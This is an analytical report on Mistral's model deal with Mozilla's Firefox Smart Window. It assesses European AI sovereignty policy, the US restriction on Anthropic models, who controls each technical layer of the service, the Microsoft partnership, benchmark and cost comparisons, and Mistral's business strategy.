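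- Mistral wants computing to be private and predictable. Smart Window users share servers and have a daily limit of unknown size.
- Mistral wants customers to be able to control and audit the running system. Firefox users can read the browser's published code, but they can't inspect what happens on the servers.

Firefox users can switch models, delete Memories, or close Smart Window and go back to ordinary browsing. This choice is useful, and few AI assistants offer as much, but it is much weaker than what Luxembourg got.

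A technically skilled user can come closer to Mistral's definition by connecting Smart Window to a model on their own computer. Mozilla gives instructions for two free programs, Ollama and Lemonade Server. Mistral Small 4 is too big for this, so the user would need a smaller Mistral model. Mozilla's Lemonade example sets the model's working memory to 8,192 tokens, which is too small for the 10,000-token prompt assumed earlier for a question about several shop pages. The user also needs a Mozilla account. An individual can therefore have sovereign AI in Firefox, but only with a weaker assistant and some work at the command line, and the September deal did not make this easier.

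### What European governments are trying to achieve

European policy on technological sovereignty is mainly about computing capacity, cloud services and what public authorities buy. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published a package of sovereignty measures. Its main AI measure is the proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

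The Commission started from the decline of European cloud providers, whose share of the EU market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. Three non-European companies control over 70%. The Commission warned that foreign laws may require these companies to hand over data, and that a decision by a foreign government or company could interrupt the service. The jurisdiction and continuity goals address almost exactly these two dangers.

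To deal with them, the Commission proposed to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and to grade cloud services by how independent they are of foreign control. Each member state would assess which public services need which grade. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains the top two of the four grades. At level 3, a company controlled from outside the EU cannot normally supply the service, with an exception for "associated" countries. Level 4 removes the exception and requires the provider to control all its software and to show that nobody outside the EU controls how that software develops.

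Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services and AI (including very large computing centres), and €2 billion for open source over seven years. Most of these are targets for attracting investment, so they don't show how much public money governments will spend.

None of the Commission's four stated aims for the Act concerns consumer products. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes the Commission describing the grades as a framework "for the public sector", and *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, treats public procurement as the main instrument. The Commission does want Europe to develop its own advanced AI. The Act would support research on frontier AI and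 AI for industry, and the European Commission's *Strengthening Europe's tech sovereignty* (2026) adds secure models for the energy sector. The package also says citizens should have a wider choice of technology, but the Commission expects them to benefit mostly through hospitals, power grids and public services.

National plans have a similar emphasis. Germany's governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to build a "Deutschland-Stack", a shared set of cloud, AI and software components for public administration. At a summit in Berlin that November, the French and German governments announced plans to work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on AI for civil servants. The French government's advisory council on AI called for a European preference in public purchasing, more demand from large industrial firms, and computing power reserved for European frontier research.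 In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council also regrets that "AI for all" is becoming harder to achieve. That is the closest these documents come to Mistral's "everyone", though the Council did not propose a consumer product as the remedy.

A browser assistant is therefore a marginal part of what European governments mean by sovereignty. Mistral's data centres and ministry contracts are much more central, and the company could satisfy all of these policies without any Firefox users.

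### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, nine days after the Commission published its package, the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to exclude only foreigners, so it turned both models off for everyone and restored them on 1 July. Its other models kept running.

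Many Europeans took the order as proof that they depended too much on American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) said that Washington had in effect used the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. Semafor's *US Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears* reported that European leaders were united in calling for their own frontier models. The French far-right politician Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral, and the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A Commission spokesman said the episode illustrated the need for technological sovereignty.

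The French AI and Digital Council connected the order with earlier cases. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and can no longer use American digital services. The Council also warned that putting servers in France would not stop the US government from cutting off an American service running on them.

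Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejected the "kill switch" reading in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). According to him, the US government seems to have wanted the models offline for everybody because of a security flaw, and it first asked Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily. Export control was the strongest legal tool it could use immediately, and it applies to foreigners. Americans lost the models too, which would be an odd result for a measure aimed at Europe.

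Christakis is persuasive about the motive, but continuity depends on what a government can do, whatever its reasons. He accepts this, writing that a single government's decision took away a capability the whole world had been using. Some commentators expected Europe to gain from the shock. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that a gradual loss of access might never have felt urgent enough to make Europeans act.

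The episode strengthens the case for Mistral's open weights much more than the case for the Firefox deal. Nobody outside Anthropic could restart Fable 5 because nobody else had the weights, whereas anyone with suitable servers can run Mistral Small 4. But Europeans had valued Mythos 5 for finding security flaws in banks and hospitals, and a small model in a browser can't do that job. Smart Window also belongs to an American company, so it could face the same kind of order.

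### Testing the deal layer by layer

An answer from Smart Window depends on several layers of technology, and a different company controls almost every one. The table shows who could interrupt each layer, who could be required to disclose data, and what a European could use instead.

| Layer | Who could interrupt it | Who could have to disclose data | European user's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
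| Mistral, the model's maker | Mistral, for any copies it runs | Mistral | Another developer's open model |
| Weights under Apache 2.0 | Nobody, once someone has a copy | Nobody, since the file contains no prompts | None needed |
| Inference, host undisclosed | The host or Mozilla | The host | A local model, or an account with a European host |
| Chips and cloud | The cloud company; the US government, for new chips | The cloud company | European clouds, but no equal to Nvidia's chips |
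| Mozilla proxy | Mozilla or the US government | Mozilla | A custom model, which bypasses the proxy |
| Firefox | Mozilla, for updates and accounts | Mozilla, for account data | A browser built from Firefox's public code, without Smart Window |
| Exa's search index | Exa or Mozilla | Exa | Ordinary search with Qwant or Ecosia |

#### Mistral and its owners

Mistral is a French company, so French and EU law apply to it first. It also has a business in the United States, which may let American courts demand data from it.

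Mistral's shareholders come from several continents. The company named ASML, BNP Paribas, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the state of Luxembourg among the investors in a €3 billion round led by Samsung. It also named many American investors, including Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures, the venture-capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst, and funds managed by BlackRock. It did not give the size of each holding. Minority shareholders can't normally order a company to cut off its users, so their nationality has little effect on day-to-day continuity. It matters more for industry, because part of any profit will go abroad, and it would matter a great deal if the owners wanted to sell. France can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, which gives Europe some protection against a sale to a foreign buyer.

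#### The weights

The model is the most sovereign layer. The Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so neither Mistral nor a future owner can withdraw Mistral Small 4 from people who already have it. If Mistral went bankrupt, Mozilla could keep offering the model. But the licence covers only the published version, and Mistral could keep a later one private.

Smart Window already had this protection before Mistral arrived, because the OpenAI model that Mistral's replaced also had open weights under the same licence. Alibaba's model on the menu does too. Replacing OpenAI with Mistral made the menu better for industry, and perhaps for language, but hardly changed continuity.

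#### Inference, cloud and chips

The companies have not said who runs the model or where, though there are some signs that Mistral runs it. If Mistral uses its own European servers, it is subject mainly to European law as the host. If Google or another American company hosts the model, the US government could order that company to stop hosting it or to hand over data. In either case, zero data retention limits how much data the host could hand over, provided it keeps its promise not to retain any.

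Whoever runs the model probably uses Nvidia chips, since Mistral recommends them. The US government already restricts exports of the best chips to China and could do the same to other countries. Restricting exports to Europe would threaten expansion and repairs, though machines already there would keep running. Chips are the hardest layer to replace, and no browser deal could affect that layer.

#### The Mozilla proxy

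Every question to a ready-made model passes through Mozilla's proxy server, which makes the proxy the most important layer for an ordinary user. Even if the model, servers and chips were all French, an American company would still receive the prompt first.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 allows American authorities to demand data that certain American service providers control, even if it is stored abroad. Mozilla says it does not keep chats without permission, so there should be few old conversations to disclose, but it does hold account details and some technical data. Its privacy notice does not settle whether a court could make Mozilla record future conversations.

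The US government has no obvious reason to restrict a small model that anyone can download, so a repeat of the June order is unlikely here. Sanctions against individuals are a more realistic danger. If the US sanctioned another European judge, Mozilla might have to close the judge's account, and Smart Window does not work without one. The service also carries a commercial risk, since Mozilla can end it at any time and depends on Google for most of its income.

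#### The browser and the search index

Firefox itself is fairly safe. Its code is public, an installed copy would keep working if Mozilla closed, and other groups already maintain browsers based on it. Those groups could not easily copy Smart Window, because it relies on Mozilla's accounts and servers.

The search index is harder to replace. Its supplier, Exa, is based in San Francisco and says the index includes 1.4 trillion web addresses and 100 billion documents. Mozilla could change supplier, but its instructions for custom models do not describe a way for users to do so.

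A user who distrusts Exa can use an ordinary search engine instead. Mozilla lists the French company Qwant and the German company Ecosia among its search providers. On the day it announced the Exa partnership, Mozilla added the Dutch search engine Startpage in five European countries, according to PPC Land's *Startpage wins built-in Firefox search slot in 5 European countries* (2026). These services return links, though, so the user has to do the reading the assistant would have done.

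A simpler way to avoid most of the American layers is to open Mistral's own chatbot in a browser tab. The prompt then goes to Mistral without passing through Mozilla's proxy. The user loses the connection to tabs and history and must accept Mistral's data retention rules. For someone who cares mainly about European jurisdiction, this older route is better than the one the companies announced in September.

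### An American who chooses Mistral

Mistral is a foreign supplier for a user in Ohio, so choosing it makes her slightly less sovereign if sovereignty means independence from other countries. Mistral still counted her among the people who would benefit, since two of the three launch countries are in North America.

Fortune (2026) reported from a conference in June that Lacroix, Mistral's technology chief, did not think the company's appeal lay mainly in not being American. Daniela Braga, who runs the data company Defined.ai and spoke on the same panel, saw European and Middle Eastern suppliers as useful counterweights, so that the United States and China would not control all frontier AI between them.

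Mozilla takes a similar view of sovereignty. When it announced a research partnership with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, it said Canada could lead on AI sovereignty and presented open-source software as the way for countries to cooperate on it. An American organisation can promote Canadian or European sovereignty without contradicting itself if independence comes from open technology that anyone can take over and run.

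The June order partly supports this view, because Americans also lost access to Fable 5. A person in Ohio may reasonably want a model that her own government can't withdraw overnight. The weights of Mistral Small 4 give her that, but Smart Window does so only partly, because her government could give orders to Mozilla. She could get the same protection from Alibaba's or OpenAI's open models.

For her, then, "sovereign" means little more than having another supplier to choose from. That is a real benefit in a concentrated market, and it is the one Mozilla described in its announcement when it talked about competition and choice.

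### A French user on an American cloud

Suppose Google hosts the model and the user lives in Lyon. This is plausible, since Mozilla used Google's cloud when it compared Mistral's earlier models with their rivals.

The deal serves the language goal because a French-speaking Firefox user gets answers in French from a French company's model. It may not serve the industry goal, since Google may owe Mistral nothing for running the published weights. It fails the jurisdiction goal because the user's question goes from Mozilla to Google, both American companies, and Google would still control the machines if they were in a Paris data centre.

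If Google stopped running Mistral Small 4, Mozilla could restore it by moving the open weights to another host, perhaps within days. It could not do this with a closed model such as Gemini. But continuity still depends on Mozilla deciding to make the move, because the user in Lyon can't do so herself without setting up a custom model.

Mozilla could improve her position cheaply. Mistral charges 10% above its list price for processing in a chosen region. The earlier estimate put the cost of Mistral's regular users in Firefox at $46,000 to $5.8 million a year, so European processing for all of them would add about $4,600 to $580,000. Covering only users in France would cost less. The proxy would remain American, but Mozilla could at least promise that the model ran in Europe. Mozilla hasn't made this promise, which suggests either that European processing was not a priority or that it had a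 technical reason for another arrangement.

Even that would not be enough for sensitive public work under the Commission's proposed standards. A service under American control could not reach level 4, and could reach level 3 only if the United States qualified for the exception. The standards apply to cloud services for public authorities, so Smart Window does not have to meet them.

### Microsoft and the "sovereignty buffer"

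Mistral had a much larger American partner before Mozilla. On 21 July 2026, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced a multibillion-dollar agreement under which Mistral is adding thousands of Nvidia's latest chips in Europe and Microsoft has committed to use part of the capacity. Microsoft also added Mistral's Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 models to Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and Medium 3.5 to Copilot Studio, its tool for building assistants. The companies plan to seek business customers together.

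According to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft* (2026), customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, will be able to use Mistral's data centres in France. They can also run Mistral's models on their own premises, disconnected from Microsoft's cloud. This option gives them better continuity than anything in Smart Window, because an order to Microsoft would not immediately stop a disconnected machine.

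Leevi Saari, an EU policy researcher at the AI Now Institute, sees a different purpose. He told Raconteur that Mistral gives Microsoft a "sovereignty buffer". European banks, hospitals and ministries are under pressure to rely less on American suppliers. If Microsoft can offer them a European model, they have less reason to leave, so a "sovereign" product helps keep them dependent on an American company. The analyst Richard Windsor agreed that Microsoft wanted to secure a place in Europe's sovereign AI market, if such a market develops.

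Microsoft's statements fit this account. It placed Mistral's models in its "sovereign cloud portfolio" and presented the deal as part of its commitments to Europe. But nobody has shown that customers stayed with Microsoft because of Mistral, and Microsoft had other reasons to sign. Patience (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?* that Microsoft also needed computing capacity, and called Mistral one option among several.

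Saari's argument applies to Mozilla in a weaker form. A French model makes an American assistant easier to launch in France and Germany, and two French news reports credited Mistral with the launch. A user who wanted to avoid American technology might see Mistral's name and look no further, although the proxy and the search index have not changed. But Mozilla has no large contracts with European banks to defend, and any buffer would protect a beta product with perhaps a few hundred thousand users. Mozilla also did not advertise Smart Window as sovereign in its own post, and it has long argued for competition when it had little to gain from it.

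### Whether foreign partners make Europe stronger

The reply to Saari is that Europe can't build independent AI without customers, and some of the largest are foreign. Data centres cost so much that their builders need buyers who will commit for years. Mistral wants up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030 and is asking European companies to pledge long-term demand together because none of them could support such a project alone. A commitment from Microsoft makes the plan easier to finance. The buildings, engineers and operating experience will still be in Europe if Microsoft later leaves.

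Open weights add to this because European companies and universities can adapt Mistral's published models without asking permission, and keep the results if Mistral changes its strategy or owners. Saari himself accepts part of the case. He told Raconteur that Mistral was Europe's "best-integrated" champion and competed by giving customers more control over their models. In the same article, technology entrepreneur Arndt Schwaiger said Mistral did not need to match the American giants in size because it could succeed with efficient open models and trusted European service.

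The weak point of the reply is who gets to use the new capacity. In June, a month before the Microsoft deal, the French AI and Digital Council warned that data centres in France would not solve the problem if their computing power went mainly to American technology companies. Microsoft has taken only part of Mistral's capacity, but neither company has said how much. If Microsoft's share is small, it is helping to pay for European independence, but if it has most of the capacity, Mistral is acting more like a data-centre provider for Microsoft. The commentator's blog european.cloud noted that Microsoft took no new shares in Mistral, which leaves Mistral freer to change partners than it might have been if Microsoft had invested and gained voting rights.

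The Firefox deal is too small to make much difference to this argument. Even at the top of the earlier estimate, Mozilla would pay about $5.8 million a year for Mistral's answers. That is not enough to build a data centre, and it is far less than the €3 billion Mistral raised from investors in one round.

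## Mistral's position against US model providers

Mistral is far behind the leading American AI companies in model quality, revenue and consumer use, and it has no browser of its own. The Firefox deal does almost nothing to close the gaps in model quality and revenue. It gives Mistral a place in another company's browser and some extra users, but even the high estimate of 1.9 million regular users is tiny compared with ChatGPT's audience. Smart Window doesn't need the strongest model, though, and Mistral Small 4 suits it better than the rankings suggest.

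### Mistral's best model and its rivals

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. The version it launched on 27 October gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). About 60% of the score comes from tests whose questions or answers are private, so developers can't easily train their models to pass them.

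American models lead the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Google later released Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis found slightly better than Carbon and about 17% cheaper per task.

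Mistral's strongest model, Mistral Large 4, which the company released in preview on 6 October, scores 26. The table compares it with Mistral's smaller models (Artificial Analysis, *Mistral*) and with OpenAI's September flagship (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | 57 | $6.24 | 22.2 minutes |
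| Mistral Large 4 (high effort) | 26 | $2.06 | 20.0 minutes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 5 | $1.04 | 4.6 minutes |
| Mistral Small 4 (with reasoning) | 4 | $0.04 | 1.7 minutes |

Large 4 costs a third as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper still, at about 94 cents a task, or about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's cost. It scores 57, more than twice as high as Large 4, for less than half the money. Saari told Raconteur that cost-effectiveness was part of Mistral's strategy, but on this index Small 4 is cost-effective and the two larger models are not. The comparison may differ for a bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers, because it pays for machines and electricity instead of Mistral's list price, and it can't run GPT-6.2 Sol that way.

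Large 4 scores highest in office work, the kind of work Mistral sells. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, calculated separate scores for the four parts of the index. Large 4 got 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Without the same breakdown for the American models, these scores don't show whether Mistral is any closer to them in office work.

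Mistral is also behind China in open weights. In October, the best open model on the index was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 46 points, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Mistral had called Large 4 the strongest open-weight AI outside China, which may be true, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 20 points higher.

### Why Small 4 can suit a browser despite a low score

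Small 4's score of 4 matches the median for other open models of 40 to 150 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis. Its input price is half the group's median, and its output price is two-thirds of the median. It finishes a task in 1.7 minutes, against a median of 4.6, and generates less than half as much text.

The score is also a weak measure of how well a model helps with browsing. Coding and science make up half the index, and few people will use Smart Window for physics research. In October, Artificial Analysis removed AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents. That task is closer to comparing several shop pages than most of the remaining tests are. Mistral AI had reported that Small 4 scored 0.72 on AA-LCR.

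Smart Window may not use the mode of Small 4 that Artificial Analysis scored. With reasoning on, the model takes about 14.5 seconds to begin its answer. With reasoning off, it takes 1.6 seconds, but Artificial Analysis gives no index score for that mode. Few people would wait 14.5 seconds for a page summary to start, so Mozilla has probably turned reasoning off. If so, Firefox users get a faster but probably weaker model than the one in the ranking.

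The best American models would be hard to offer for free. The table below applies each developer's list price to the question assumed earlier, with 10,000 tokens of input and 300 of output. It leaves out discounts for repeated input and any extra tokens used for reasoning.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One question | Five questions a day for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.0017 | $3 |
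| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.023 | $42 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.092 | $168 |

For 1.9 million regular users, Small 4 would cost Mozilla about $5.8 million a year, GPT-6.2 Sol about $80 million and GPT-6.2 Astra about $320 million. At $320 million a year, Mozilla would exhaust its reserves in a little over four years. The stronger models can also be slow. GPT-6 Astra takes almost four and a half minutes to begin an answer at maximum effort, but only 3.3 seconds at its lowest setting.

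Mistral's real competitors for this job are therefore other small or cheap models, starting with the two beside it on the menu, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The three are hard to rank independently because few older models have scores on the new index. Raschka found new totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his gallery that Artificial Analysis covers.

In Mistral's own tests on AA-LCR, Small 4's answers averaged 1,600 characters, while Qwen models' answers ran to between 5,800 and 6,100 for a similar score. Shorter answers are faster and cheaper to generate. But Mistral chose the tests and did not specify in its text which Qwen models it meant. The version of Qwen3-235B that Mozilla used in May also has no separate reasoning mode, so its answers in Firefox may be much shorter than those in Mistral's comparison.

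### The missing evidence on French

Good French is the clearest reason for Mozilla to prefer Mistral over another cheap model, but also the hardest to check. Raschka notes that the Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text and doesn't fully measure ability in other languages. Artificial Analysis has a separate Multilingual Index, based on the Global-MMLU-Lite test, but doesn't count it in the main score.

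Global-MMLU-Lite consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many languages. A model can do well by understanding a question in French and picking the right letter, but a Smart Window user needs clear French sentences that accurately report a web page's content, which may be in English. A high score would be encouraging but wouldn't settle whether Small 4 writes better French than Gemini or Qwen.

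Mistral discusses no French test in its launch post for Small 4, and Mozilla tested the model's languages but published no results. Mozilla could easily design a fair test by giving the three models the same French pages and questions, hiding the models' names, and asking French speakers to judge the answers for accuracy and style. Mistral's French origins and its statements about training make an advantage in French plausible, but it remains unproven until someone publishes such a test.

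The Firefox deal doesn't by itself improve Mistral's models. Success with short answers in a browser would do little to close the gap with US models in coding or science.

### Revenue and computing

On 8 September 2026, eight days before the Firefox announcement, Mistral announced that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Mistral called it the largest equity round ever by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics, the investment firm PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund led the round. The fund is a European Commission initiative (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*), so the EU now has a financial interest in Mistral as well as a political one. Raconteur had put the company's value at €12 billion in September 2025, so it rose by about three-quarters in a year.

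Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* compared Mistral's valuation with Anthropic's $965 billion and OpenAI's $852 billion. Anthropic's valuation was about 40 times Mistral's.

The gap in revenue is even wider. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told the two reporters that the company was on track for $1 billion of annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the contracts and subscriptions a company has at a given moment, so Mistral will take in less than that during 2026. Anthropic reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion in its securities filing of 2 November, or about $1 billion every five and a half days.

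Investors are nevertheless paying more for each dollar of Mistral's revenue. Mistral's valuation is about 24 times the annual revenue it expects to reach in December, while Anthropic's is about 14 times its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. These ratios are not perfectly comparable, but the difference suggests that investors expect Mistral to grow quickly from a small base, or that they highly value having a European supplier. Bergqvist said it was important for Europe to have its own AI provider because politics had already affected access to AI.

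Mistral plans to spend the €3 billion on frontier research, computing capacity to train larger models, and expansion abroad. At the exchange rate Landauro and Howcroft used, that is about $3.5 billion, or a fifth of what Anthropic earned in one quarter. Mistral can't match American spending from its own funds, which helps explain why Microsoft's commitment to its data centres is so important.

Mistral describes itself as the only AI company in the world that builds the "full stack" of open-weight models, the computing they run on, and the products that use them. The claim depends on the word "open-weight", because Google also builds models, data centres and products, on a far larger scale, but keeps its best models closed.

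The Firefox deal is too small to affect these comparisons. In the high case, Mozilla would pay Mistral an estimated $5.8 million a year, or 0.6% of Mistral's $1 billion revenue target. Mistral says it supports more than 125 large companies. If they brought in all of that revenue, each would pay an average of $8 million a year. The true average is lower because Mistral also has smaller customers and individual subscribers, but a single large bank could still pay Mistral more than Mozilla would.

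Mistral may receive whatever money Small 4 earns in Firefox, though the new evidence for this is slight. Artificial Analysis tracks only one company that sells online access to the model, and bases its price and speed figures on Mistral's own service. With few other hosts to choose from, Mozilla is somewhat more likely to be buying directly from Mistral.

### Mistral's consumer audience

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That same month, Google reported that its Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users. Both figures are more than a year old and include people who only ask an occasional question. Mistral's closest equivalent is the one million downloads of its Le Chat apps in their first two weeks.

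Even if Firefox brought Mistral 1.9 million regular users, that would be less than 1/400 of the number ChatGPT had a year earlier. Adding 15,000 users, the low estimate, would make no visible difference.

Mistral does better by share of text prompts, the requests that people and programs send to models. In July 2026, Raconteur reported that it was the only European company among the world's top ten AI developers on this measure. Raconteur didn't give Mistral's share, which could be very small because the market is so concentrated. Prompt share is also a poor guide to consumer use, because a bank's software can send thousands of prompts in an hour without anyone at the bank opening a chatbot.

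Like Firefox, the search company DuckDuckGo offers Mistral to the public. Its free chatbot, Duck.ai, includes Mistral Small 3 alongside models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. As in Smart Window, users choose from a menu that a privacy-minded American company controls.

Duck.ai also shows how such a menu can limit Mistral. The models that DuckDuckGo reserves for paying subscribers come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mistral appears only among the free models, so users may think of it as the cheap option. Its model on the list, Small 3, is also old. Mistral released it in January 2025 and had replaced it twice by that June, well before OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which is on the same list. A company that reaches consumers through someone else's product can't ensure they get its latest model.

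### Companies that own both the browser and the model

Google and Microsoft can offer people their assistants without asking another company. eWeek's *Mozilla Unveils Opt-In ‘AI Window’ for Firefox Amid User Pushback* contrasted Mozilla's choice of models with the way Microsoft built Copilot into its Edge browser and Google promoted Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI launched its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025, at first only for Macs.

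If the woman in Lyon had asked about folding bicycles in Chrome instead of Firefox, Google would have supplied the browser, the assistant, the model, the search index and the account she signs in with. In Smart Window, at least three companies supply those parts: Mozilla, Mistral and Exa.

Because Google owns the browser, the model and the account system, it has several advantages in Chrome that Mistral lacks in Firefox. It decides how prominently Chrome shows Gemini, and nobody can replace Gemini there with a competitor's model. It can connect a user's question to her existing e-mail account and later offer her a paid subscription. It doesn't have to pay another developer for each answer, and it can recover part of the cost through advertising on its other services. Its engineers can also change the browser and the model together, for example by training Gemini on the exact steps Chrome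 needs it to carry out.

Owning a browser also has drawbacks. Browsers need constant security work, and Google has faced years of antitrust cases over its control of both a browser and a search engine. A company with Mistral's revenue would have to take engineers away from models and business customers to build a browser, then persuade people to install it. The partnership with Mozilla spares Mistral that work.

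A company that owns a browser cannot be sure that people will use its other products. Microsoft makes Bing the default search engine in Edge, which comes with Windows, yet 96% of participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues did most of their searching on Google. Many people who have Copilot on their computers may likewise keep using ChatGPT.

A company doesn't need to own a browser to win consumers. ChatGPT began in 2022 as a website that anyone could visit, and hundreds of millions of people were using it before OpenAI launched its browser, Atlas. Le Chat was open to the public in much the same way. OpenAI started earlier and was already well known before Mistral had a product, but the comparison still suggests that poor distribution is not the main reason for Mistral's small audience.

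Firefox is still useful to Mistral because it is open to outside developers. Google has little reason to recommend a competitor's model in Chrome, and Microsoft sells Mistral's models to businesses while promoting Copilot in Edge. A developer without its own browser needs browsers that let people choose a model, and Firefox is one of the best known.

### The case for leaving consumers to others

Mistral may not need a large consumer audience, because its customers are organisations that can pay much more than individuals. According to Raconteur, they have mainly been regulated industries, French companies, defence firms and public bodies. These customers have strong reasons to pay for control over their data and systems. On the earlier assumptions, a Firefox user brings in at most about $3 a year, so it would take roughly 2.6 million of them to equal one $8 million business customer.

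Mistral's public statements fit this strategy. In its September funding announcement, the company wrote that organisations and governments had stopped asking who could build the most powerful model and were asking how to use AI without giving up control. The announcement repeatedly mentions enterprises but never mentions consumers. Eight days later, Mistral presented Firefox as a partner that would reach consumers for it.

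Mistral's releases over the following weeks were also for businesses and developers. Its October changelog lists Large 4, new speech models and Voice Agents, a service that lets developers build telephone or browser assistants, but no new consumer product. Voice Agents could eventually reach the public through an airline's telephone line or a shop's website, but Mistral would again supply the technology while another company kept the customer relationship.

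Mistral is becoming less dependent on its own models. It has hosted models from the Chinese developer Z.ai since the summer, and on 22 October it added GLM 5.3 Flash. Mistral charges the same input price for that model as for its own Small 4, but output costs $0.50 per million tokens instead of $0.60. Hosting other developers' models depends more on data centres and customers' trust than on a popular chatbot.

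The arrangement creates some competition for Small 4, the model in Firefox. Mistral is offering its customers, including Mozilla, a newer open model from Z.ai at a similar price. That model has 18 billion active parameters, compared with about 6 billion for Small 4, and its context window is about four times as long. Mozilla would have to test the model's French, speed and safety, and might prefer to avoid another Chinese model, but it could switch without changing suppliers.

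### The case that Mistral needs consumers

A company that ignores consumers can lose recognition. An employee who uses ChatGPT at home may ask for it at work, and a manager choosing between suppliers may feel safer with a name that colleagues know. Mistral's sovereignty argument can outweigh this familiarity in a ministry that has to consider foreign control. It will be weaker in an ordinary company that wants its staff to use the software it buys.

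Developers also learn things from consumers that they don't learn from business customers. Millions of people ask vague questions, misspell words, change the subject and try to misuse the product. A company that runs its own chatbot can see where people give up and what they ask next, within the limits of its privacy rules. OpenAI and Google can also use what they learn to build products for businesses. Mistral learns some of this from Vibe's chat mode, which has far fewer users. Smart Window doesn't make up the difference because Mistral keeps no conversations from it.

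Mistral's dependence on partners is another risk. If Apple or Microsoft removes ChatGPT from a product, consumers who like it can go to OpenAI directly, but few Smart Window users would go to Mistral if Firefox removed its models. Without loyal users of its own, Mistral has less leverage when a partner asks for a lower price.

These arguments explain why Mistral would want consumers, but they don't show that it needs them to succeed. Anthropic also sells mainly to businesses and owns no major browser, yet it earned $17 billion in a quarter. That is the best evidence that an AI company can grow very large without a product as popular as ChatGPT.

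Anthropic attracts businesses with top-ranked models. Mistral can't simply copy that approach, so it has to attract them with control, European hosting and, for its small models, price. Mensch's warning in October that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier models suggests he doesn't think control alone is enough. The €3 billion will help with this more than Firefox can, since a much better model would give both businesses and consumers a reason to choose Mistral.

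For now, the business strategy looks sound, and using partners to reach consumers adds little cost. Mistral risks little by supplying Small 4 to Mozilla. The risk would be much greater if it treated the partnership as a substitute for its own chatbot and let Vibe's chat mode decline, because it would then depend on Mozilla for recognition, which Smart Window rarely provides.
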